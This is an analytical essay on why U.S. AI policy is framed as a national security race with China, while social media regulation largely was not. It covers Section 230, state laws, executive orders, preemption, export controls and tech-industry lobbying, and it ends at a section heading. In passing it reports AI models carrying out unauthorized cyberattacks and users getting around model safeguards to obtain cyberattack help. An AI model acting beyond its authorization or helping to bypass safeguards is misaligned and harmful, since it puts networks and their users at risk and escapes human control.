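# The national security race framing of AI and its near absence in social media regulation

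## How social media and frontier AI came to be regulated in the United States

The United States regulates social media and frontier AI through narrow federal statutes, state laws, lawsuits and executive orders. Congress has passed no comprehensive law for either industry. Social media are services such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, where users post material for one another. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which come mainly from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

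American politicians have mostly debated social media as a matter of free speech, privacy, competition and child safety, but they often describe frontier AI as a contest with China that the United States might lose if it adopts strict rules.

### Social media

The main federal rule on social media predates social media. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of an anonymous user's message accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* explains that the court did so because Prodigy exercised "editorial control" by screening posts with software and having "Board Leaders" remove messages that broke its guidelines. Four years earlier, another court had cleared CompuServe, a competitor that did not review what others posted. Moderating message boards therefore exposed a company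 to a legal risk it could avoid by leaving them unmoderated.

Congress undid the Prodigy ruling in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, the law bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and from holding it liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not the service. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled in *Zeran v. America Online* that this is true even after the victim has told the company about the lie. Section 230 does not cover content that a company develops itself, and it does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking.

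Section 230 suited the wider policy of the decade. In 1997 the Clinton White House published a framework for electronic commerce, arguing that the private sector should lead and that a "market-driven arena", not a regulated industry, would bring innovation and lower prices. A joint statement by the United States and its ally Australia recommended a "light touch" where regulation proved necessary (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998). The stated aim of both documents was the growth of commerce, and the joint statement was also meant to help governments, businesses and consumers in both countries.

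Later Congresses added laws on particular problems. A 1998 statute requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent. Broader bills stalled. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The bill would have given platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to minors. Bills on personal data also failed despite support in both parties, as Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) note in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*.

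State legislatures passed laws on some of the issues Congress had not addressed. California passed a general privacy law in 2018 and, in 2022, a law on how companies design online services that children are likely to use. In 2023, Utah became the first state to require a parent's consent before a minor could open a social media account. Industry groups challenged many such laws in court, usually on free speech grounds.

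Lawsuits were the other route to regulating social media. In October 2023 more than forty states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, alleging that it had built features to keep young people on its services while knowing that they could do harm. The focus on design matters because Section 230 is a direct obstacle to claims about harmful posts but might not block claims about how a product is designed. The Congressional Research Service describes the results of design claims as mixed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car crash, because the claim concerned Snap's own product. In 2019 a different appeals court had rejected a claim that the dating app Grindr lacked the safety features to stop a man from impersonating his former partner.

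### Frontier AI

"Frontier" has no fixed technical boundary, since the best models of one year are ordinary the next. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that two years earlier people knew AI mostly for simple tasks such as looking up information and making images. According to the article, frontier models now solve complex problems independently, write their own internal code and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and they have usually based it on the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. Some recent proposals use the developer's research spending instead.

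Congress began working on AI much earlier in the industry's life than it had with social media. In 2023, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026), Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer set up a bipartisan working group of four senators. The group held nine "AI Insight Forums" with outside experts and published a roadmap for Senate committees in May 2024, but no general statute followed. Axios (2024) reported that by December 2024 the mood in Congress had shifted from urgency about regulation to a hands-off approach.

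Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, who left the negotiations after the 2024 election. Hickok and Rotenberg, who work at the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, partly blamed Schumer's decision to hold the forums behind closed doors, which left the public with little understanding of the proposals or of the need to act. They had made the same objection to Schumer in June 2023, so they are not neutral on the question. Secrecy may have weakened support for a bill, but the election better explains why the talks collapsed when they did.

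President Joe Biden had meanwhile acted without Congress. His executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order relied for its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. A president can revoke an earlier president's executive order, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. Three days later Trump signed another, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence," which called for an action plan. Colorado Legislative Council Staff, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observed that national policy is defined mainly by executive orders of this kind, because no federal statute defines it.

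The states passed their own AI laws, as they had with social media. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that build or use AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit to take reasonable care against discrimination. Colorado's legislators later rewrote it, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors free markets, expected the governor to sign a replacement that would in effect end the original. In August 2026, the state's attorney general proposed rules to carry out the Colorado AI Act, according to the law firm Proskauer.

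### Preemption and export controls

Much of the federal debate about AI now concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the preempted laws would include California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers of every size to post a summary of their models' training data. The draft would still require frontier developers, but not start-ups, to publish reports.

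A federal law can set a floor, which leaves states free to be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. The federal minimum wage is a floor of $7.25 an hour, and California requires more than twice that. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, appears to be a ceiling, at least on the subjects it covers. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and maintain risk management plans. The announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes a "uniform national standard" meant to prevent a patchwork of state regulations, which stricter state audits would recreate.

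Section 230 has limited social media companies' liability since 1996, in part by barring states from imposing liability that conflicts with it. AI developers have no such settled protection, because a chatbot's answer is arguably content that the company helped to develop, which Section 230 does not cover.

Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. A president cannot void state laws by order, so the administration had to challenge them in court one at a time or ask Congress to override them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act and released a framework that, according to the law firm Reed Smith, called for preempting state laws that impose undue burdens or undermine a national strategy of "global AI dominance."

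Export controls are government limits on selling listed goods abroad. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required companies such as the American chip designer Nvidia to get a license before they sell certain advanced AI chips to China. The department has changed the rules several times since, including in November 2026, as Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. These controls restrict who may buy the equipment for building frontier models, but they don't limit what American developers may build. They have no close equivalent in the regulation of social media, which depends less on scarce hardware that the United States and its allies can withhold.

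### The position in December 2026

By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing seemed to have the best prospects. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said nothing else had a chance of passing before 2027. That month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. The same draft can thus combine preemption with strong federal powers, so support for overriding state laws does not always mean support for light regulation.

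None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterm elections, and AI has become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the chamber was acting too slowly. He proposed a select committee on AI, outside evaluation of models and possibly a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and stronger export controls (Giella, 2026). In the plan, he also praised the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill from the earlier fight over large online platforms. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump will still be able to veto its bills.

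### Why the comparison is puzzling

American companies lead in both social media and frontier AI, and both industries face strong Chinese competitors. TikTok grew under the Chinese company ByteDance, and Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build capable AI models. Critics accuse both industries of serious harm. Yet only frontier AI is widely governed as a contest between countries. Even some supporters of more oversight use the language of rivalry. In an announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin argued for the FRONTIER Act by saying that innovation and guardrails are both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries."

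The history of social media suggests that fear of China does not by itself explain why Congress has passed no general AI law. Congress left social media largely alone for more than two decades, a policy that began with arguments about commerce that did not depend on a foreign rival. Partisan disagreement and industry opposition can also stop a bill on their own. If the idea of a race has a separate effect, the evidence must be more specific, such as the votes of particular legislators or the terms of particular bills.

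The technologies also differ in ways that could justify different treatment. A model that can break into computer networks has an obvious military use, unlike a photo-sharing service. Concerns about national security also need not involve rivalry with another country. Hickenlooper's letter lists cyberattacks and biological risks among the national security problems that AI poses, but does not mention China.

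National security also figured in the debate about social media. Russian use of American platforms in the 2016 election alarmed both parties for a time, and in 2024 Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok because of its Chinese ownership. Facebook's executives warned that breaking up the company would help Chinese firms take its place. The "near absence" of the race argument from social media regulation therefore still has to be tested, by establishing how often companies invoked China and whether this changed what lawmakers were willing to do.

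## Three kinds of national security claim about a technology

When American politicians say that a technology threatens national security, they may mean that a foreign state is misusing it, that a foreign company makes it, or that a rival country is getting ahead in it. These claims lead to different laws, so counting how often people mention China or Russia is of little use without also recording which claim they are making.

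An interference claim is the claim that a foreign state is using a technology, whoever owns it, to harm the country. For example, Russia covertly used Facebook, an American platform, in this way in 2016. The danger comes from the foreign state's agents, so the usual remedy is to make their work harder. A government can impose sanctions on them, or require companies to find fake accounts and disclose who paid for political advertisements. Interference claims are therefore often a reason to regulate the domestic companies whose services the foreign state exploits.

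A foreign-product claim is that a product is dangerous because a rival state could control its maker. The claim doesn't require evidence that the rival has already done anything with the product. The remedy is to ban the product, keep it off government systems or force its sale, as Congress tried to do with TikTok. In September 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models that anyone can download (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). A foreign-product claim gives no reason to regulate domestic companies, even if they collect the same data, and those companies may gain customers from a ban.

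A race claim is the claim that a country is competing with a rival state over a technology, so that slowing its own developers endangers it. The danger comes from the rival's progress. Trump made a race claim in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." The race argument starts from a race claim and concludes that domestic regulation should be light. Lobbyists often shorten it to a phrase. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote the head of a technology trade group who called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation "important in the race against China."

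People who make interference or foreign-product claims want the government to restrict something, while people who make race claims usually want it to refrain. A domestic company such as Facebook has a motive to play down the threat of interference, which makes it a weak point the government must secure, and to play up the threat of a race, which makes its success something the government must protect. A company can challenge a ban in court, but if the government refrains, people harmed by the absence of a rule have no law to challenge.

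The federal government can refrain from regulating a technology and still take a good deal of action. To stop states from regulating AI, Trump's order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue them over their AI laws, and it directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

### Races, arms races and commercial competition

A race in the strict sense has a finish line and a prize for whoever crosses it first. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 compares the contest over AI to the space race, whose finish line was the Moon landing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the nearest equivalent for AI, which it calls the dominance doctrine. Supporters of this doctrine expect that the first country or company to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over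 all others.

They reason that AI will eventually do most AI research itself, so even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. The leader could then develop weapons and defenses good enough to disable its rivals' forces cheaply. The doctrine also assumes that developers will keep control of what they have built. Someone who rejects all of this can still make a weaker race claim. Schumer made one when he warned that if the United States falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind economically, militarily and scientifically. His warning is about relative position, so it doesn't depend on the race having a finish line. Arbel and Tokson dispute the premise that AI has one.

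An arms race is a build-up of weapons by two or more states in response to each other, and it need not end. It often grows out of the security dilemma. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes it, one state acts to make itself safer, others cannot tell whether it plans to defend or attack, so they take precautions of their own, and everyone ends up less secure. In a strict race, a state that expects a decisive prize has reason to go faster, but a state in an arms race can gain from a treaty that limits both sides, because much of the danger comes from the joint build-up. Arbel and Tokson add that politicians who talk of a race may help start an arms race, since each country can take the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent.

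In ordinary commercial competition, a company that falls behind loses sales and may win them back with a better product. Governments routinely regulate industries that face foreign competitors, including cars, chemicals and prescription drugs. To make a race claim, a speaker has to add that losing the competition would endanger the country, for example because its military depends on the same technology.

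The national-champion argument is that governments should spare large domestic companies from regulation or break-up because foreign companies would otherwise take their place. Facebook's executives used it against proposals to break up their company. This argument is about the size and survival of particular companies, while a race claim is about the progress of a whole country, and the two can conflict. Someone who thinks many competing laboratories innovate faster than one giant could cite the race with China as a reason to break up the giant. In his December order, Trump complained that differing state laws are hardest on start-ups, which is a race argument but not a national-champion argument.

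### Securitization theory

Political scientists call the process by which an issue becomes a matter of security "securitization." Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The process begins when a speaker, the "securitizing actor," declares that something, the "referent object," is under threat. The referent object is often the state, but it may be an economy or a way of life. The declaration is a "securitizing move," and it becomes securitization only if an audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts that the threat is real and grave. The speaker can then take measures that the normal rules would not allow.

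According to the review article *'Securitization' revisited*, securitization theory treats security as the product of an agreement between speaker and audience, not as an objective feature of the issue. A researcher can therefore study how AI became a security issue without first settling how dangerous it is.

The audience is the least developed part of the theory. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won a vote in Parliament. The 1998 book gives little help in deciding which of these audiences counted. Wæver later conceded that the term needs "a better definition and probably differentiation."

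*Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures* (Floyd 2016) makes a more basic criticism, that democracies often respond to threats with ordinary policies rather than exceptional measures. Researchers have found this in migration, climate change and HIV/AIDS, and those whose theory requires broken rules will miss such cases or count them as failures. The 1998 book is unclear on whether securitization requires emergency action. In one passage emergency action is a component of securitization, and in another it is enough to argue the threat so convincingly that emergency action would be legitimate. In reply to a similar criticism, Wæver argued that researchers need the exceptional form to tell security policy from any other policy.

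Floyd proposes a looser test that partly answers this reply. In this test, securitization succeeds when a speaker identifies a threat, the speaker or someone under the speaker's orders then acts differently, and the speaker justifies the action by citing the threat. Even an ordinary action counts as security policy if the speaker justifies it this way. The drawback is that no audience has to agree, so a president can securitize an issue alone.

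Whether the United States has securitized frontier AI depends on the test used. Trump's December order passes Floyd's test, because he named a threat, created the task force and justified it by the need to win the race. The answer is less clear on the 1998 account, because the audience with the power to override state laws is Congress, and it had not done so by early December 2026. The measure is also unusual for the theory, which mainly describes governments claiming powers they normally lack, while a race claim more often supports freeing companies from rules they would normally face. The TikTok law fits more easily, since Congress accepted that there was a threat and voted for an extraordinary remedy.

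### Hard cases

Supporters of a ban on exporting advanced chips to China usually defend it with a race claim, even though the ban restricts American companies. Their main fear is that China will catch up, and because the chips are American, this is not a foreign-product claim. In June 2026 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, backed a bill to make American cloud companies verify who uses their chips remotely. "In the AI race, China will buy what it can and steal the rest," he said in the committee's announcement, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The same month FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter calling for Congress to review chip exports as it reviews foreign military sales, and for location checks on chips to combat smuggling.

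These rules burden companies that sell chips or rent them out, but one proposal would help the companies that build frontier models. The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers a right of first refusal on advanced chips before they go to countries under an arms embargo, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). A race claim can thus benefit one part of an industry at the expense of another.

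Export controls can also rest on an immediate concern about misuse, whether China is ahead or behind. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the rule covered allies as well as rivals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mills, the department acted after a report that users could get around the models' safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

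A rule requiring the government to check people's backgrounds before they could work on frontier AI models would mix two kinds of claim. The rule would guard against a foreign state recruiting or planting an employee, which is the subject of an interference claim. But the harm that supporters fear is often the loss of a lead. When senators objected in January 2026 to Chinese nationals' access to American national laboratories, they called China "our main competitor in the race for AI dominance" (The Washington Times, 2026).

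Opponents of a strict rule can also appeal to the race. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad, and warns that excluding these researchers would push them toward foreign competitors. It proposes matching the checks to the job, with the most rigorous for the few employees who could copy a model's files or disable its safeguards. A narrower law already exists for military suppliers. According to Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organization, the defense policy act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys, including standards against insider threats.

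A law requiring tests for bioweapon risk need not involve any of the three claims. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to powerful models before release. The agency would check whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would make sense even if China had no AI industry, because the attacker could be a terrorist with no link to a foreign state.

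Supporters of such a law may also make an interference claim, that a foreign state will use an American model to build the weapon. Opponents may make the race argument, that testing will delay American models while Chinese laboratories carry on. Legislators also combine several dangers in one bill. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, defines an "incident" at a military AI contractor to include theft of a model, infiltration by a foreign adversary and undisclosed capabilities related to biological weapons.

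### When a race claim supports regulation

Laboratory security is the clearest case in which a race claim supports regulating AI developers. A rule can widen a country's lead if it slows the rival more than it slows the country itself. If stricter security delayed American laboratories by two months but prevented a theft that would have saved Chinese laboratories six months, the American lead would be four months longer than without the rule.

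Copying is already common. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models so they could train their own models on the answers. In July 2026, according to Defense One (2026), former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American intelligence agencies should do more to protect AI companies from Chinese espionage.

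Some members of Congress have drawn the same conclusion. In June 2025 Gottheimer, Moolenaar and others introduced a bill directing the NSA to write a security "playbook" for advanced AI (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). Representative Darin LaHood, another sponsor, argued for it by saying that China plans to replace the United States and is stealing data to do so (Fox News, *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*). Lawfare reported that the defense policy act for 2026 gave the NSA a similar task.

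Such guidance leaves the decision to the companies. The race claim could also support binding security standards, which would be regulation in the full sense. A company could object that strict security slows its researchers or drives some of them abroad. The company and the government would then disagree about whether the standards delay their own country more than its rival.

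## The China argument made by social media companies

Facebook's executives began telling Congress and the press in 2018 that breaking up or restricting the company would help its Chinese competitors. Trade groups and former security officials soon extended the argument to the whole industry. Companies therefore did raise China in the debate, and "near absence" more accurately describes the arguments lawmakers accepted. The companies used the argument mainly against antitrust bills, sometimes against privacy rules, and seldom in debates about children.

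### Facebook's executives

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political research firm that had harvested information from 87 million Facebook users. An Associated Press photographer took a picture of his notes. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* quoted his prepared answer on breaking up Facebook, a brief version of the national-champion argument: American technology companies were a "key asset for America," and "break up strengthens Chinese companies."

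At the hearing, Zuckerberg raised China on a different subject when Senator Orrin Hatch asked what legislation might prevent another such scandal. Zuckerberg said companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that the rules must still let American companies innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." This was closer to a race claim, and it concerned a form of AI.

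Three months later the news site Recode asked Zuckerberg whether he feared calls to break up Facebook. According to Axios' *Tech giants' new defense* (2018), he answered that if American companies did not export their services, "the alternative, frankly, is going to be the Chinese companies." Some lawmakers were open to this argument. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said a month earlier that he hesitated to "kneecap" American companies if Chinese ones would replace them.

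Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, made the same case on CNBC in May 2019, a week after one of the company's co-founders called for it to be broken up. According to *Facebook breakup could boost China rivals*, she said Americans also worried about the power of Chinese companies, and "those companies are not going to be broken up." Within two and a half years, Chinese regulators were trying to break up the payments app Alipay.

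Zuckerberg made a moral version of the argument in a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019, published as Facebook's *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019). He said that almost all the major internet platforms had been American a decade earlier, and that six of the top ten were now Chinese. He accused TikTok of censoring mentions of protests, even in the United States, and warned that another nation's platforms might set the rules for speech. He made a similar point to Congress at an antitrust hearing in July 2020.

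### The security officials' letters

The argument mattered most in the fight over antitrust bills. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved six bills aimed at the largest technology companies. Two proposals later advanced in the Senate. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped big platforms from favoring their own products, and the Open App Markets Act would have loosened Apple's and Google's control of app stores.

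That September, twelve former national security officials, including Leon Panetta and Dan Coats, wrote to House leaders. They argued that restricting large American technology companies but not Huawei, Tencent or Alibaba could impede innovation "critical to maintaining America's technological edge," and they asked Congress to study the security effects before going further. Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) noted that several of them had joined the boards of organizations that worked for technology companies or took their money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cited a later Politico investigation that tied all twelve to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The institute also found the letter similar in wording to a white paper from the Computer & Communications Industry Association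 (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook.

The American Economic Liberties Project (2021), an anti-monopoly group, and four allied organizations argued in response that companies serve shareholders and will court Beijing when doing so is profitable, that monopolies suppress the inventions a country needs, and that concentration gives foreign spies a few very valuable targets. They also blamed Facebook for TikTok, arguing that it had killed Vine, an American video app, and left a gap in the market. This example is weaker than the rest of their case because Twitter owned Vine and closed it.

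The Biden administration also rejected the officials' reasoning. In his July 2021 executive order on competition, Biden rejected the idea of tolerating monopolies at home to counter monopolies abroad. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, saw the threat from China as a reason for antitrust, saying that American technology leadership had to be "built on competition, not on concentration" (Laskai and Foster 2024).

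A second letter, *Open Letter from Former Defense, Intelligence, Homeland Security, and Cyber Officials* (Clapper, Harman, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), came in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. It discussed Russia more than China. The officials credited American platforms with exposing Russian atrocities and blocking cyberattacks, and warned that a duty to give all business users equal access would let foreign adversaries into American software. Unlike most people who make claims about foreign interference, they saw the companies as a defense against it and thought regulating them was dangerous.

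A footnote disclosed that Jeh Johnson's law firm had clients in the technology industry with an interest in the legislation. The letter listed another signatory, Frances Townsend, only by her former White House post, although she had helped lead the national security board of a Facebook-funded group.

In the third letter, O'Brien, Kudlow and colleagues (2022), former officials of the first Trump administration, urged Congress to minimize "tax and regulatory burdens" on technology. They wrote that China would welcome any federal action that weakened the industry. Citing tax disclosures, Fang (2024) reported in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms* that CCIA had paid Robert O'Brien's consulting firm at least $1,012,500. The letter did not mention the money, and CCIA continued to cite O'Brien as though he were a neutral expert.

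Given these payments, Congress had little reason to treat the letters as independent expert advice, though the payments do not prove that the officials were wrong or insincere.

### Frances Haugen's testimony

In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had leaked internal research, told a Senate subcommittee that in her last job there, her counterespionage team had tracked Chinese operators who used Facebook to surveil Uyghurs around the world. She called the "consistent under-staffing" of such teams a national security issue, according to Rev's transcript (2021). *Facebook whistleblower* (Bateman, 2021) quotes her as saying that the team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about.

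McGregor and Barrett (2021), in *Facebook whistleblower undercuts Zuckerberg’s China defense against breaking up Big Tech*, concluded that Facebook could hardly be a counterweight to China if Chinese agents were exploiting its weak security. This was their own inference, and Haugen, the whistleblower, opposed breaking up the company and wanted Congress to regulate it.

Haugen's evidence is relevant to the officials' later claim that the West relies on the platforms' size to resist hostile states. A large company can afford more investigators than a small one, but it has to choose to employ them. Haugen put Facebook's profit at about $40 billion a year, which suggests that a lack of money did not stop it from hiring more investigators, though she also said the company struggled to hire.

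### Whether the argument stopped the antitrust bills

The argument influenced the text of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. When the Senate Judiciary Committee took up the bill in January 2022, Senator John Cornyn said he feared it would "reward our adversaries," above all China, according to CCIA's *Majority of Senate Judiciary Committee Agrees*. The version the committee voted on covered TikTok as well as American platforms and did not require companies to share data with firms the government considered security risks, as *Bills targeting Big Tech to go before US Senate panel* reported. The committee approved it 16 to 6.

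Neither Senate bill reached the floor before that Congress ended. A CCIA campaign (2022) attributed the outcome to concerns about national security, privacy, content moderation and inflation. Lobbyists have an interest in saying their arguments worked, and the list doesn't show how much each concern mattered.

The Los Angeles Times' *How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022) drew on 45 interviews and gives the best account of how the antitrust bill failed. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat close to Biden, said he sympathized with the argument about competitiveness with China. But a dispute about speech "proved deadly" to the bill. Legal academics, some of whom had received Google funding, argued that the bill could make it harder for platforms to remove misinformation and hate speech. Four Democrats wanted changes, but Republicans would have abandoned the bill if its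 sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, had made them.

Several other causes contributed. The companies and their trade groups spent more than $100 million on lobbying in two years, and the companies spent $130 million on advertising, mostly in swing states. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Klobuchar blamed the delay on Democrats' decision to put a tax and spending bill first. The American Prospect (2023) blamed Schumer for letting time run out even though lawmakers generally believed they had the votes, which Schumer disputed.

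On this evidence, the China argument gave some hesitant lawmakers another reason to hesitate, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Schumer never called a vote, so there is no roll call to test this. Private vote counts from 2022 would help, especially if they recorded why each senator was undecided. The most telling case would be a senator who supported the bill in committee, withdrew that support over China, and still withheld it after an offer to fix the speech provisions. Public statements are weaker evidence because a senator worried about attack ads would rather cite national security.

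### The American Edge Project

Facebook also paid for the argument through the American Edge Project, an advocacy group incorporated in late 2019. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reported that the group received $38 million from Meta, Facebook's parent company, over its 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. It received another $47.5 million the following year from donors it did not have to name.

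*Working the Refs*, an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reports that American Edge gave eight of its member organizations grants of between $7,500 and $25,000, and that several of them then published articles or promoted its material. American Edge also commissioned five polls. In one, 81 percent of voters thought it dangerous for the United States to fall behind in technology. A 2021 poll by Vox and Data for Progress found that 59 percent supported breaking up the large technology companies. The two results are compatible, because a voter can fear falling behind and still doubt that Facebook's size prevents it.

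In August 2021 American Edge released a television ad against the antitrust bills, warning that "overreaching bills" would strengthen America's adversaries. The ad then showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia with a question about who would lead the future, and closed with the line "We must protect our competitive edge."

By 2024 the group had turned to AI. Between February and June it spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads warning that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. In one ad, it called AI regulation "pro-China legislation." In May 2025 it announced a seven-figure campaign around an ad that opens by declaring America "in a race with China." The ad's closing words, quoted in Axios' *New ad on the AI race* (2025), repeat the 2021 line about the competitive edge.

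The organization made nearly the same argument about AI that it had made about platforms. This shows that one company carried the argument from platforms to AI, but not that its advertising persuaded anyone in either case.

### The 2025 memorandum

The government later defended American platforms without mentioning China. In a February 2025 White House memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), Trump threatened tariffs against countries that impose discriminatory taxes, fines or rules on American companies. Its targets included digital services taxes in France, Italy, Britain, Turkey and Canada. Trump also ordered an investigation into whether European Union or British rules push American companies to moderate content in ways that undermine free speech.

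The memorandum briefly mentions national security, but its main complaints are about lost revenue, jobs and sovereignty, and most of the governments it names are allies. It is also about foreign regulation, so it offers no argument against Congress regulating the same companies at home. Ten months later, when Trump wanted to stop American states from regulating AI, he did invoke a race with adversaries.

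### Why the argument had limited hold

One weakness of the argument in 2018 was that Facebook had no strong Chinese competitor in its home market. Quartz observed that most of China's internet giants had not meaningfully expanded abroad. Jim Lewis, a former State Department official, told Axios that Chinese companies faced "significant obstacles" to expanding, partly because customers did not trust them with their data. TikTok's growth later removed this weakness, but it also gave Congress the narrower option of acting against TikTok and leaving the question of regulating Facebook open.

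Hostility to China did not make legislators like Senator Dan Sullivan lenient toward Facebook, whose harms affected Americans directly. Sullivan told Haugen that Xi Jinping led America's biggest rival of the century, but he spent most of his questions to her on children's mental health. He predicted that in twenty years people would ask, "What in the hell were we thinking?"

Facebook was also poorly placed to make this argument. CNN (2021) called criticism of the company a rare point of agreement between Democrats and Republicans. Zuckerberg had spent years trying to bring Facebook to China, and McGregor and Barrett cite analysts' estimates that the company earned $5 billion a year from advertisers based there. In 2025 a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had worked on tools to help China stifle dissidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Former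 Exec Sarah Wynn-Williams Testifies on Facebook's Courtship of China*.

Distrust and visible harm do not fully explain the contrast with AI. Transformer cited a poll in which voters of both parties preferred a careful approach to AI over being first, yet the race argument has gone much further for AI than for social media. Military use is a clearer difference between the two technologies, since the former officials could cite only the platforms' indirect value against hackers and propaganda.

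Opponents of platform regulation who wanted to raise the stakes often invoked AI. The AI Now Institute quotes a warning from the antitrust debate against "dismantling US firms that invest heavily in AI." In 2022 a vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to a general privacy bill because the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI."

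## Election security after 2016 and the partisan backlash

Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election made American social media a national security issue. For about three years leading members of both parties treated it as one, and the federal government set up offices to find foreign propaganda and warn the companies about it. In 2025 the second Trump administration closed or cut back these offices, which it accused of censoring Americans.

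### The Russian campaign

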